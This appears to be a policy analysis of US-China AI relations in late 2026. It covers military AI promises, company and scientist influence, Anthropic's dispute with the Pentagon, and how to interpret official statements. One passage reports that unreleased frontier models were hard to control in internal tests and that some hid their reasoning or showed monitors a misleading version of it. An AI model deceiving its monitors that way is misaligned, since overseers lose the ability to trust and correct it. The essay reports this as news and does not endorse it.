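Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains at least two different promises. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human.

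The difference affects weapons already in service. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would often be too slow. A rule about "any" decision would seem to ban the automatic setting, but a rule about "major" actions probably would not. The word "involved" is just as vague. If a commander sends 200 drones over an area with instructions to hit any radar that switches on, a human has launched the operation but nobody has chosen the individual targets.

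Bessent has no command over the military, so for the promise to bind American forces, Trump would have to instruct Hegseth, who would have to change or reaffirm the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a weaker requirement than human approval of every strike. The services, the new command and their contractors would then have to apply the directive, and some of the contractors set their own limits on military use of their models. In China, Xi could issue the order himself as chair of the Central Military Commission, but the AsiaOne report quotes no Chinese official, so it does not show that Xi understood the promise as Bessent did.

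An outsider could look first for a joint text or two matching national texts, then for a revised American directive, and then for orders, training rules or purchases on either side that assume a human operator. The guidance that the Pentagon planned to send out by 4 December would be an early place to find such a rule, if anyone leaks or publishes it. None of this evidence would show whether a person triggered a particular drone strike, because the crater looks the same either way. Only the system's records could show that, and the state that owns them would have to hand them over.

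Until governments share such records, a quick explanation after an accident may be more useful than the promise. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel would be of little use if the official who answered it knew no more than the Chinese spokesman in January 2007. Each government would need to connect it to someone the armed forces must tell the truth. Even then, the other side would have to judge whether a slow or confused answer reflected deception or poor coordination.

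### The security services

A promise about the military may not cover the intelligence agencies. The CIA, which ran the U-2 flight of 1960, and China's Ministry of State Security are both civilian bodies. If either sent an AI agent into a foreign computer network, its lawyers could argue that it had made no "military decision". In the interview where he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, but he did not suggest that the understanding would stop them.

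An earlier promise shows how hard it is to judge compliance. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal commercial secrets for the benefit of its own companies. Security companies recorded a fall in Chinese hacking of American firms, though it had begun before the agreement. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, who they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security, over a hacking campaign that had allegedly continued into that year. The charges fit two explanations. Xi's promise may have restrained the army's hackers better than the ministry's, or he may have let it lapse as relations with Washington worsened.

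American law requires the president to approve CIA covert action in writing, so a covert operation that broke an AI agreement would probably reflect a presidential decision. Outsiders have no similar clue about Chinese operations. Even in the United States, ordinary spying does not need presidential approval for each operation, and it is much harder to know how much of it a president has heard about.

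The services also tell leaders whether the other side is keeping its word. Xi might be willing to keep humans in charge of Chinese weapons only while he believes that Trump is doing the same with American ones, and that belief would come largely from his intelligence agencies and the PLA. Trump depends on his own agencies in the same way. These agencies have a reason to over-report violations, because missing one would disgrace them, while a false alarm can be defended as caution. A rumour about a secret autonomous weapon, as flimsy as the one behind the KGB's warning in 1962, could end a leader's restraint even if his aims hadn't changed.

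Security officials can also limit who meets foreigners. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal confidential information. The restriction is good evidence that officials feared leaks, but it does not show that the researchers were working on weapons.

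American restrictions have had similar effects. According to Lewis and colleagues, Kulacki complained in 2007 that Chinese scientists could not attend aerospace conferences in the United States and that American space experts could not talk to their Chinese counterparts. His understanding of the anti-satellite test came from talking to Chinese colleagues. If AI researchers from the two countries cannot meet, fewer people will be able to correct a mistaken guess about why the other country built a system.

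## How much the aims of AI companies and scientists count

A leader can order an army to keep humans in charge of its weapons, but most of the people who build frontier models work for companies, and neither Trump nor Xi normally tells those companies what to build. A company's aims can affect what its country does with AI because the company can act without permission, change what its government wants, or refuse something its government asks for. A company may have more power to do one of these than another. Nvidia, for example, has had unusual influence on American chip policy, but it cannot ship an H200 to China without a licence.

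### Acting without permission

In both China and the United States, AI company managers can start a training run without asking the government. American managers can also use the finished model inside the company for as long as they like. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer thought the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

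Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so "many" could mean a small share of the staff. But neither company disputed the main point in its reply. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost, and also mentioned delays in training a recent model, which had given the company time to improve security. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's aims than an executive's post on social media, though outsiders have only the company's word for it.

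Companies have factions too. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit first. Employees can resign, leak or refuse to work on a model, but they cannot release one or formally block its release. An analyst forecasting a release date should therefore study the executives first and treat staff opinion as one of the pressures on them.

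A Chinese analyst who judged American capability by public releases would underestimate it, though the companies have not hidden that they have stronger models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and presented the proof publicly.

Chinese companies have to deal with regulators before they offer a model to the public. Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI rules, translated in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to Qian's *China’s AI Landscape*, a company must finish developing a model before submitting it, and the process then usually takes two to five months. The system does not cover models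 that a company uses only internally, or its operations abroad. On paper, then, Chinese managers have about as much freedom as American ones to train a model and use it in-house.

In practice, Chinese companies have less freedom to pursue their own aims because they need chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. They also heard that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia hardware, which Chinese companies reached through partners abroad. A large Chinese training run may therefore depend on two governments, because Chinese officials limit imports and the American Commerce Department now licenses chips for many of the foreign data centres.

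Companies' freedom to publish model weights is less secure. In July, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to keep weights private. But that same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Graylin offers three explanations: the laboratories had not heard about the plan, officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than a general ban on open weights. The earlier meetings make the first explanation less likely for the largest companies, though smaller laboratories may not have attended. Under all three explanations, the laboratories could publish freely in July only because officials had not yet decided to restrict them.

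### What Chinese founders want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly made AGI a long-term aim. In 2025 he said the company was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and other media as well as text. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a more ambitious process. He argues that an AI system cannot keep improving by studying existing data, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. It would have to act in the physical world, learn from the results and eventually redesign its own training and architecture. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes both men's views and similar ones at Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller developers.

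Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Wu as exceptions. On this account, most Chinese developers compete to make models cheaper, get more people to use them and build them into cars, phones and robots. Some of the disagreement comes from how people define AGI. People at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that it meant a system "smart enough to do human work" and was one long-term goal among several. A founder could have that goal and still spend most of the company's money on products such as shopping assistants.

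A scientist's stated aims can also be a poor guide to their employer's. In 2025, Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. That April, before Tencent announced his appointment, Yao argued in his essay *The Second Half* that researchers should now care less about new training methods and more about choosing problems that matter in the real world. Although the essay is good evidence of what Yao thought, it is weak evidence of what Tencent wants, because the company's executives control its budget.

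Founders also have reasons to exaggerate. Z.ai's chief executive described his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it would profit if AI systems needed ever more of it.

Other companies do more than their stated aims suggest. MiniMax's peers in China widely regard it as a commercial company without AGI ambitions, but in February 2026 it announced that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said that one of its systems had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian thinks both were attempting recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that builds better AI, although neither used the term. An analyst will learn more from how much research a company has automated and how many chips it uses than from whether its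 founder talks about AGI.

### What the model register shows

Qian also examined more than 6,000 entries in China's public registers of AI models and algorithms, updated to November 2025. Private companies had dominated model development and deployment since 2023. State-owned companies filed far fewer models, with seven from the computer maker Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. State hospitals and banks mostly used AI as chatbots for patients and customers. The large private companies built on their existing businesses, so Alibaba concentrated on shopping and Tencent on entertainment.

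Five provinces accounted for more than 80 per cent of development and deployment. Their local governments pay companies to file models, so the number of filings partly reflects how much they pay. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for some foundation models.

Only 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing process by the end of 2025, and another 435 applications had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Most of the other entries in the figure of 6,000 are probably algorithms, which companies file separately under older rules, and one company can file many. A good deal of work also doesn't show up in the registers, because all of DeepSeek's successive models appear under a single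 entry.

This is strong evidence that China's public AI market is not one national project. It can't rule out a secret project, because companies and the army do not have to register research that the public never uses. Computing power is a better place to look for one, because a government would find it harder to hide a move to take control of the country's computing power than to leave a model off a register. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to bring computing power under central control, which a state-led attempt at AGI by the American method would require.

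That could change. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and central and local governments are seeking stakes in other start-ups. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because foreign customers may distrust a state shareholder.

### Changing what the government wants

American companies have used rivalry with China to argue for very different policies. Transformer, which collected the examples below, quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, as saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 proposals for the government's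 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and asked for looser copyright rules and faster construction of data centres.

In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The lobbying's effect on policy is harder to show. California's governor vetoed the safety-testing bill, but his main published objection was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. Both sides of the chip debate said America had to beat China. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who advised Trump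 on AI, agreed with Nvidia that it was better for Chinese models to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. Biden's officials followed something close to Anthropic's reasoning, and Trump's mostly followed Nvidia's until November 2026. The companies probably influenced how officials tried to win more than whether they wanted to.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his access to Trump to negotiate what share of the proceeds from H200 sales to China Nvidia would pay. On 1 December 2026 he told congressional investigators that Trump had first demanded half. Huang offered 15 per cent, the share Nvidia had already agreed to pay on the weaker H20, and they settled on 25 per cent. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) takes this account from a transcript that two House committees released. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim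 Teter, also ran a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip exports to China, according to a report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026).

Huang had a reason to present the deal as the president's idea, since Congress was asking why his company's chips had gone to China. But if his account is right, Trump was already willing to allow the sales by the time they were negotiating the percentage. Huang may have persuaded him earlier, or Trump may have seen the sales as a source of revenue himself. Either way, Trump was willing to waive a security restriction in exchange for money.

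The Megaspeed affair shows that this influence had limits, because Trump let the new chip rule go ahead even though Nvidia stood to lose sales. But Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive less than two weeks after resigning, and supporters had set up a "war room" to lobby Trump on his behalf, according to CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026). They evidently thought the president had a say in who ran a private company.

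Chinese companies try to influence policy too, usually less openly. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how Tencent promoted the more neutral term "deep synthesis" when officials began to worry about deepfakes, and how the government later used that term in the title of its 2022 regulation. Tencent had changed the language, but officials still required companies to label synthetic content and register the algorithms.

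### Refusing a government request

The best American test of whether a company can refuse government demands began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

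On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). He did not object to military work in general. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, says Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks.

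In March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two separate laws. Trump also ordered the whole government to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.
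- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many built-in limits might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in the government's favor in three major cases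 since 2018.

Anthropic could refuse, but it says the resulting designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before it sold shares to the public. The refusal was therefore a costly signal of its limits, and few companies without Anthropic's revenue could have afforded it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for turning down the Pentagon.

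Anthropic opposes domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but it objects to autonomous weapons because it considers AI not yet reliable enough. If its models improve, it could drop its limit on autonomous weapons without changing its principles.

One company's refusal also has little effect on what a military can do if other suppliers agree. More than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on its Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026), but employees cannot impose such limits. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" supports the conclusion that it did not want a supplier to decide whether it could build fully autonomous weapons. It does not prove that the Pentagon had decided to build them, though a Chinese analyst might read the dispute that way.

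Chinese officials have many ways to overrule a company. They can refuse a filing, withhold approval for imported chips, buy a stake or stop employees from travelling. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The best-documented use of this power is the cancellation of the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in November 2020. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the government in a public speech, and Xi himself then decided to cancel the sale, according to Sheehan. An executive who remembers this response to a speech would expect a harsher one for openly refusing the army.

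Outsiders know of no Chinese AI company that has publicly refused a military request and then taken the government to court, but companies may still resist quietly. A manager can claim a shortage of chips or assign weak engineers to the project, and the official who made the request may never find out. This is a kind of agent slack, but it is far less useful to a foreign government than a public refusal, because nobody outside can count on it.

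### Scientists and the rules

Sheehan's work is the best evidence that Chinese scholars influence AI policy. He starts with the wording of a finished regulation and works backwards to find who introduced each idea. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, began with the party's fear of losing control over the news. They also protect workers scheduled by algorithms, because academics and journalists had documented how delivery apps endangered their riders. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) often drew on experts from think tanks under other ministries when drafting rules.

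One weakness of the method is that someone who starts from finished rules will find the ideas that succeeded and miss those that officials ignored. Sheehan was also studying rules about online content. The CAC already had the job of controlling that content and wanted help with it, so scholars had a powerful agency interested in their ideas.

Scientists have had some success in getting Chinese leaders to take AGI seriously. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI at a session chaired by Xi. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called for work on "swarm intelligence" and for developing general and specialised models in parallel. Qian found close matches in earlier speeches by two leading scientists. The officials who drafted the plan may have taken the ideas from those speeches or from the wider field, where they were common. Either way,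 the ideas were about making AI more capable, so they provide little evidence of scientists' influence on safety.

Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same Shanghai conference but came away with different impressions of frontier safety in China. Triolo thought that Xi's speech there was groundbreaking and that outsiders should now take China's safety researchers seriously. One leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information. Laboratories treated safety as following the rules and gave little priority to preventing the loss of control of an AI system.

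Both can be right, because a leader can adopt a new concern years before any agency enforces it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, has perhaps the strongest technical team in China for testing frontier models. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab had the legal power to demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. Scientists have probably influenced what Xi says about frontier risk, but there is much less reason to think they could get officials to stop a particular model.

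American experts have had more influence over one large decision, by joining the government. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the chip controls of October 2022 to a small group with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, was one of them, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan advised the White House on technology. Many people in this circle feared that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded both the Georgetown centre and RAND, another institute whose ideas were popular with Biden's officials. Transformer's article is critical, and Open Philanthropy is its main funder, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the foundation's role.

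Their influence shrank when the president changed. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and the administration began allowing sales of chips that the Biden administration had restricted. An American expert can therefore gain a great deal of power in one election and lose it in the next. Chinese scholars seldom get such a chance to take over a policy, but the officials they advise tend to stay in office.

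### Are Chinese companies powerless and American ones unaccountable?

The aims of Chinese companies and scientists matter even though the party can overrule any of them, as the Ant Group case shows. The party has to notice a decision and care about it before it intervenes, and by then a company may have trained the model or published its weights. Companies also act against official wishes, as they did when they placed large orders for Nvidia chips.

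The sceptic's better argument is that executives anticipate what officials want and choose accordingly. If so, the absence of visible orders is poor evidence that companies are independent. An analyst can partly test this by looking for decisions where a company's profits conflict with the government's known wishes, as they did over the H200. Outsiders can't tell whose aim prevailed when the two agree, as they mostly have over open weights.

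The opposite objection, that American companies answer to no one, is nearly true only of training and internal use, where the federal government relies on voluntary agreements. In 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon cost the company billions, and Nvidia had to bargain with the president over a share of its sales. The main difference from China is that an American company can take the government to court and sometimes win.

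For most training runs and internal deployments, an analyst in either country should start with the aims of the company's managers. For military contracts, the government's aims matter more, especially in China. The table describes the situation in early December 2026 and leaves out new legislation, which could change any of the American entries.

| Decision | US: who can start it | US: who can stop it | China: who can start it | China: who can stop it |
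|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The company's managers | The managers; no agency has a routine power to forbid it | The company's managers | The managers; party leaders; officials who control chip imports; the US Commerce Department, if the run needs chips abroad that it licenses |
| Weight release | The company's managers | The managers; possibly Commerce, if courts let it apply export law to published weights | The company's managers | The managers; party leaders; the CAC, for public services in China that use the model |
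| Internal deployment | The company's managers | The managers; employees can slow it by refusing to help | The company's managers | The managers; party leaders, if they know about it |
| Military contract | The Pentagon and the company together | Either of them; Congress, by withholding money | The army and the company together | The army or party leaders; the company could probably delay but not openly refuse |

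## Inferring intentions from official statements when officials disagree

Even when analysts know who can start or stop a decision, they have to infer what those people want mostly from what officials say, and officials often contradict each other. On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed anything meant to "control and stifle" AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). That afternoon Xi told him that their countries should make sure AI stays under human control. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. Someone could therefore quote Trump to argue that Washington rejects limits on AI, or Bessent to argue that it had just accepted one.

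### Five questions about any statement

1. Who issued it? The speaker's rank matters less than whether the speaker controls the decision. When Bessent describes chip policy, he is describing licences that the Commerce Department grants.
2. Who cleared it? Several offices normally check a readout, which is a government's own published summary of a meeting with another government. Nobody checks a president's answer to a shouted question.
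3. Who was supposed to hear it? A speech to foreign leaders may really be for voters or investors at home. Chinese officials read the Chinese version of a text and foreign diplomats often read the English one, so it helps to compare them.
4. What did it cost to say? If the speaker could drop the promise next week and lose nothing, it carries little information, however solemn it sounds.
5. Did the body that controls the money or the licences then act on it? This can take months to answer, and until then the judgment should stay provisional.

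Checking which statement matches what the government has done is often the quickest way to settle a contradiction. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Trump wanted China to get no Nvidia chip above the H100, then a week later described the more powerful H200 as the best chip that China could buy with a licence. The Commerce Department had already approved H200 exports, so only his second remark matched the licences. Bessent was well placed to know the policy, because he was due to lead the American side in the AI talks, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Even so, it is risky to build an argument on his exact words in a live interview.

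In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by accepting a loss up front, or tie its hands by making a promise that would be embarrassing or damaging to break. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops, which a government planning an attack would have wanted to keep. For AI, a comparable signal might be to admit foreign inspectors to the largest data centres, which would hurt a government far more if it planned to cheat on a training limit than if it planned to comply. A lavish summit costs the same in either case, so it is very little evidence of the host's intentions.

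In a divided government, how much a promise shows about intentions also depends on who would have to give something up to keep it. If a foreign ministry promises restraint but only the army would lose a weapon, the promise may show only what the diplomats want.

### Which documents carry the most authority

| Rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decisions of the party's Central Committee, official accounts of Politburo meetings and Xi's published speeches | Laws passed by Congress, including budgets, and ratified treaties |
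| 2 | Laws and Five-Year Plans approved by the national legislature | Executive orders and presidential memoranda |
| 3 | State Council plans, such as AI Plus | Agency rules in the Federal Register |
| 4 | Ministry regulations and notices | National strategies, White House fact sheets and readouts |
| 5 | Foreign ministry briefings and commentaries in the party's newspapers | Cabinet members' interviews, and the president's posts and remarks |
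| 6 | Provincial plans, and speeches by scholars and company founders | Bills, committee reports, and speeches by single members of Congress and company founders |

The American ranking roughly follows legal force, while the Chinese ranking gives more weight to standing in the party. Both are approximate. For example, a post by the president has no legal force, but he may sign an order to the same effect the next day.

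The more authoritative document is not always the more useful one. Accounts of Politburo meetings are usually too general for a company to learn from them what it may do next month, and a regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is much better for that. But when two texts conflict about the country's aims, the more authoritative one is the better guide. In both countries, the most important instruction may be one that outsiders never see, such as window guidance to Chinese companies or a classified American memo.

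### How far a statement should change a belief

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.4 probability that a foreign leadership would accept limits on AI training. The government then publishes a costly statement in favour of limits, and the analyst knows that the leaders cleared it. The analyst estimates that the probability of such a statement is 0.5 if the leaders would accept limits and 0.1 if they would not.

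Of 100 hypothetical leaderships like this one, 40 would accept limits, and half of those (20) would issue the statement. The other 60 would not accept limits, but a tenth of them (6) would issue the statement anyway, perhaps to mislead. The statement therefore appears in 26 cases, 20 of them with leaders who would accept limits, so the analyst's estimate of the probability that these leaders would do so should rise from 0.4 to 20/26, or about 0.77.

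Now suppose the analyst sees a 0.5 probability that the leaders clear statements of this kind before officials make them. If they don't, the official is expressing a personal view, so such a statement appears with probability 0.3 whatever the leaders want.

- Of the 40 leaderships that would accept limits, 20 clear statements and produce 10. The other 20 do not, and their officials produce 6. That makes 16.
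- Of the 60 that would not, 30 clear statements and produce 3. The other 30 do not, and their officials produce 9. That makes 12.

The statement now appears in 28 cases, and in 16 of them the leaders would accept limits. Hearing it therefore raises an observer's probability that the leaders would accept limits only to 16/28, or 0.57. The statement is weaker evidence mostly because, in 9 of the 28 cases, officials made it on their own under leaders who would have refused.

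The right answer is slightly lower than the simple average of 0.77 and 0.4, which is about 0.58, because 15 of the 28 statements in this example have no clearance. The simple average would be correct only if the analyst still thought clearance was 50% likely after seeing the statement.

When an analyst doubts that a country's leaders cleared a statement, a later act can make up for the weaker evidence. Suppose the agency that approves new computing clusters then pauses its approvals. If it would do so with probability 0.6 under leaders who would accept limits and 0.2 under leaders who would not, the analyst's belief that the leaders would accept limits rises from 0.57 to 0.80. A statement that the government wants safe AI is much weaker evidence, even when the leaders have certainly cleared it, because almost any government will say this. If the probabilities of such a statement are 0.9 under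 leaders who would accept limits and 0.7 under leaders who would not, the analyst's original 0.4 rises only to 0.46.

All these inputs are guesses, and another analyst could reasonably choose others. The calculation is still useful because it makes the analyst estimate how often a government that did not want limits would say the same thing.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Governments do not reliably judge a rival's intentions from costly signals. *Knowing the Adversary* (Yarhi-Milo 2014) examines the evidence that leaders and intelligence agencies used to judge those intentions. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other leader. Intelligence agencies concentrated on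 military capabilities, which they were good at measuring. Neither gave costly signals the steady attention that signaling theory recommends.

After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". British intelligence was following German rearmament at the time. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had the same reports on Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa. Brzezinski saw the intervention as part of a push to expand, while Vance thought Moscow was exploiting local conflicts. Carter's own view hardened abruptly after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over several summits, while the intelligence agencies kept pointing to Soviet weapons programmes and changed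 their minds more slowly.

Chamberlain's impression was disastrously wrong and Reagan's was largely right, so Yarhi-Milo's cases do not show that leaders should ignore what they learn in person. The cases also cover only British and American observers, and Chinese leaders may read Washington differently. But they do suggest how the current American government will judge China's intentions for AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A president who believes that will probably give Xi's assurances about AI more weight than his intelligence agencies do, and the agencies will probably pay more attention to Chinese chips and models.

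### Does Beijing seek AGI?

Specialists who read the same Chinese documents disagree about whether China's government is trying to build AGI, partly because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or AI with many uses.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that AGI is a top priority for the party's technology planners. Johnson first cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which lists general AI models and theory among its research goals. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson also cites a June 2025 meeting at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the AI Plus plan of that August.

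Much of this evidence is about AI in general. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018. Officials at the MIIT meeting discussed "general large models", and Johnson treats this as planning for AGI. He also applies his own label, "applied AGI", to the agents and foundation models in the AI Plus plan. If supporting any capable model counts as pursuing AGI, hardly any Chinese AI policy could count against his claim. Johnson cites Alibaba's chief executive to show what the party-state believes, though a company leader's ambitions are poor evidence of that.

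The evidence for Johnson's view is stronger below the top leadership. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city set out to explore "new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Shanghai listed several subfields of AGI it wanted researchers to study. These are commitments to AGI research by particular cities and ministries, although local governments often adopt fashionable goals without any new decision by the central government.

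ChinaTalk presented the sceptical case in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. In spring 2023 the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能, the first time top leaders had used the term. Johnson does not mention this, though it would support his argument more than the 2018 speech does. But a couple of months later, a commentary in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. MIIT then made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described would build data centres with only 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

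The funding round is better evidence than the commentary because it shows how a ministry applied the Politburo's phrase when it allocated funding. The commentary may have been one writer's interpretation. In February 2025 the same newspaper published an article in which Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi, described a transition from "weak AI to strong AI".

Kyle Chan's sceptical article for Brookings is mainly about companies. He attributes their focus on cheap, widely used models partly to government policy and partly to shortages of chips and money. To the extent that shortages explain it, the companies' behaviour is not evidence of what they would do with more chips. But ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters. They were scattered among many small clusters instead, apparently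 because nobody with the power to pool them thought AGI worth the trouble.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-type project. In 2026, another article in The Wire China called the view that China is "not AGI-pilled" a misconception, after Chinese laboratories released the advanced models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Those models are good evidence of what the laboratories can build, but they don't show what Xi wants built.

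In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the drafters called on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. In the next sentence they used a different term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, so they evidently meant two different things. Qian concludes that readers can no longer safely assume, as they could in 2017, that the term translated as "Artificial General Intelligence" means general-purpose AI.

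The plan is a high-ranking document that top leaders must have approved, but the word "explore" commits them to little. The passage sets no date or budget for AGI, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, whereas the AI Plus plan has percentage targets for 2027 and 2030. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and says state-backed laboratories interpret the AI Plus plan creatively to justify AGI research. A laboratory that cites that plan may therefore be using the leaders' words for its own purposes.

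Much of the dispute disappears once the claims about different people are separated:

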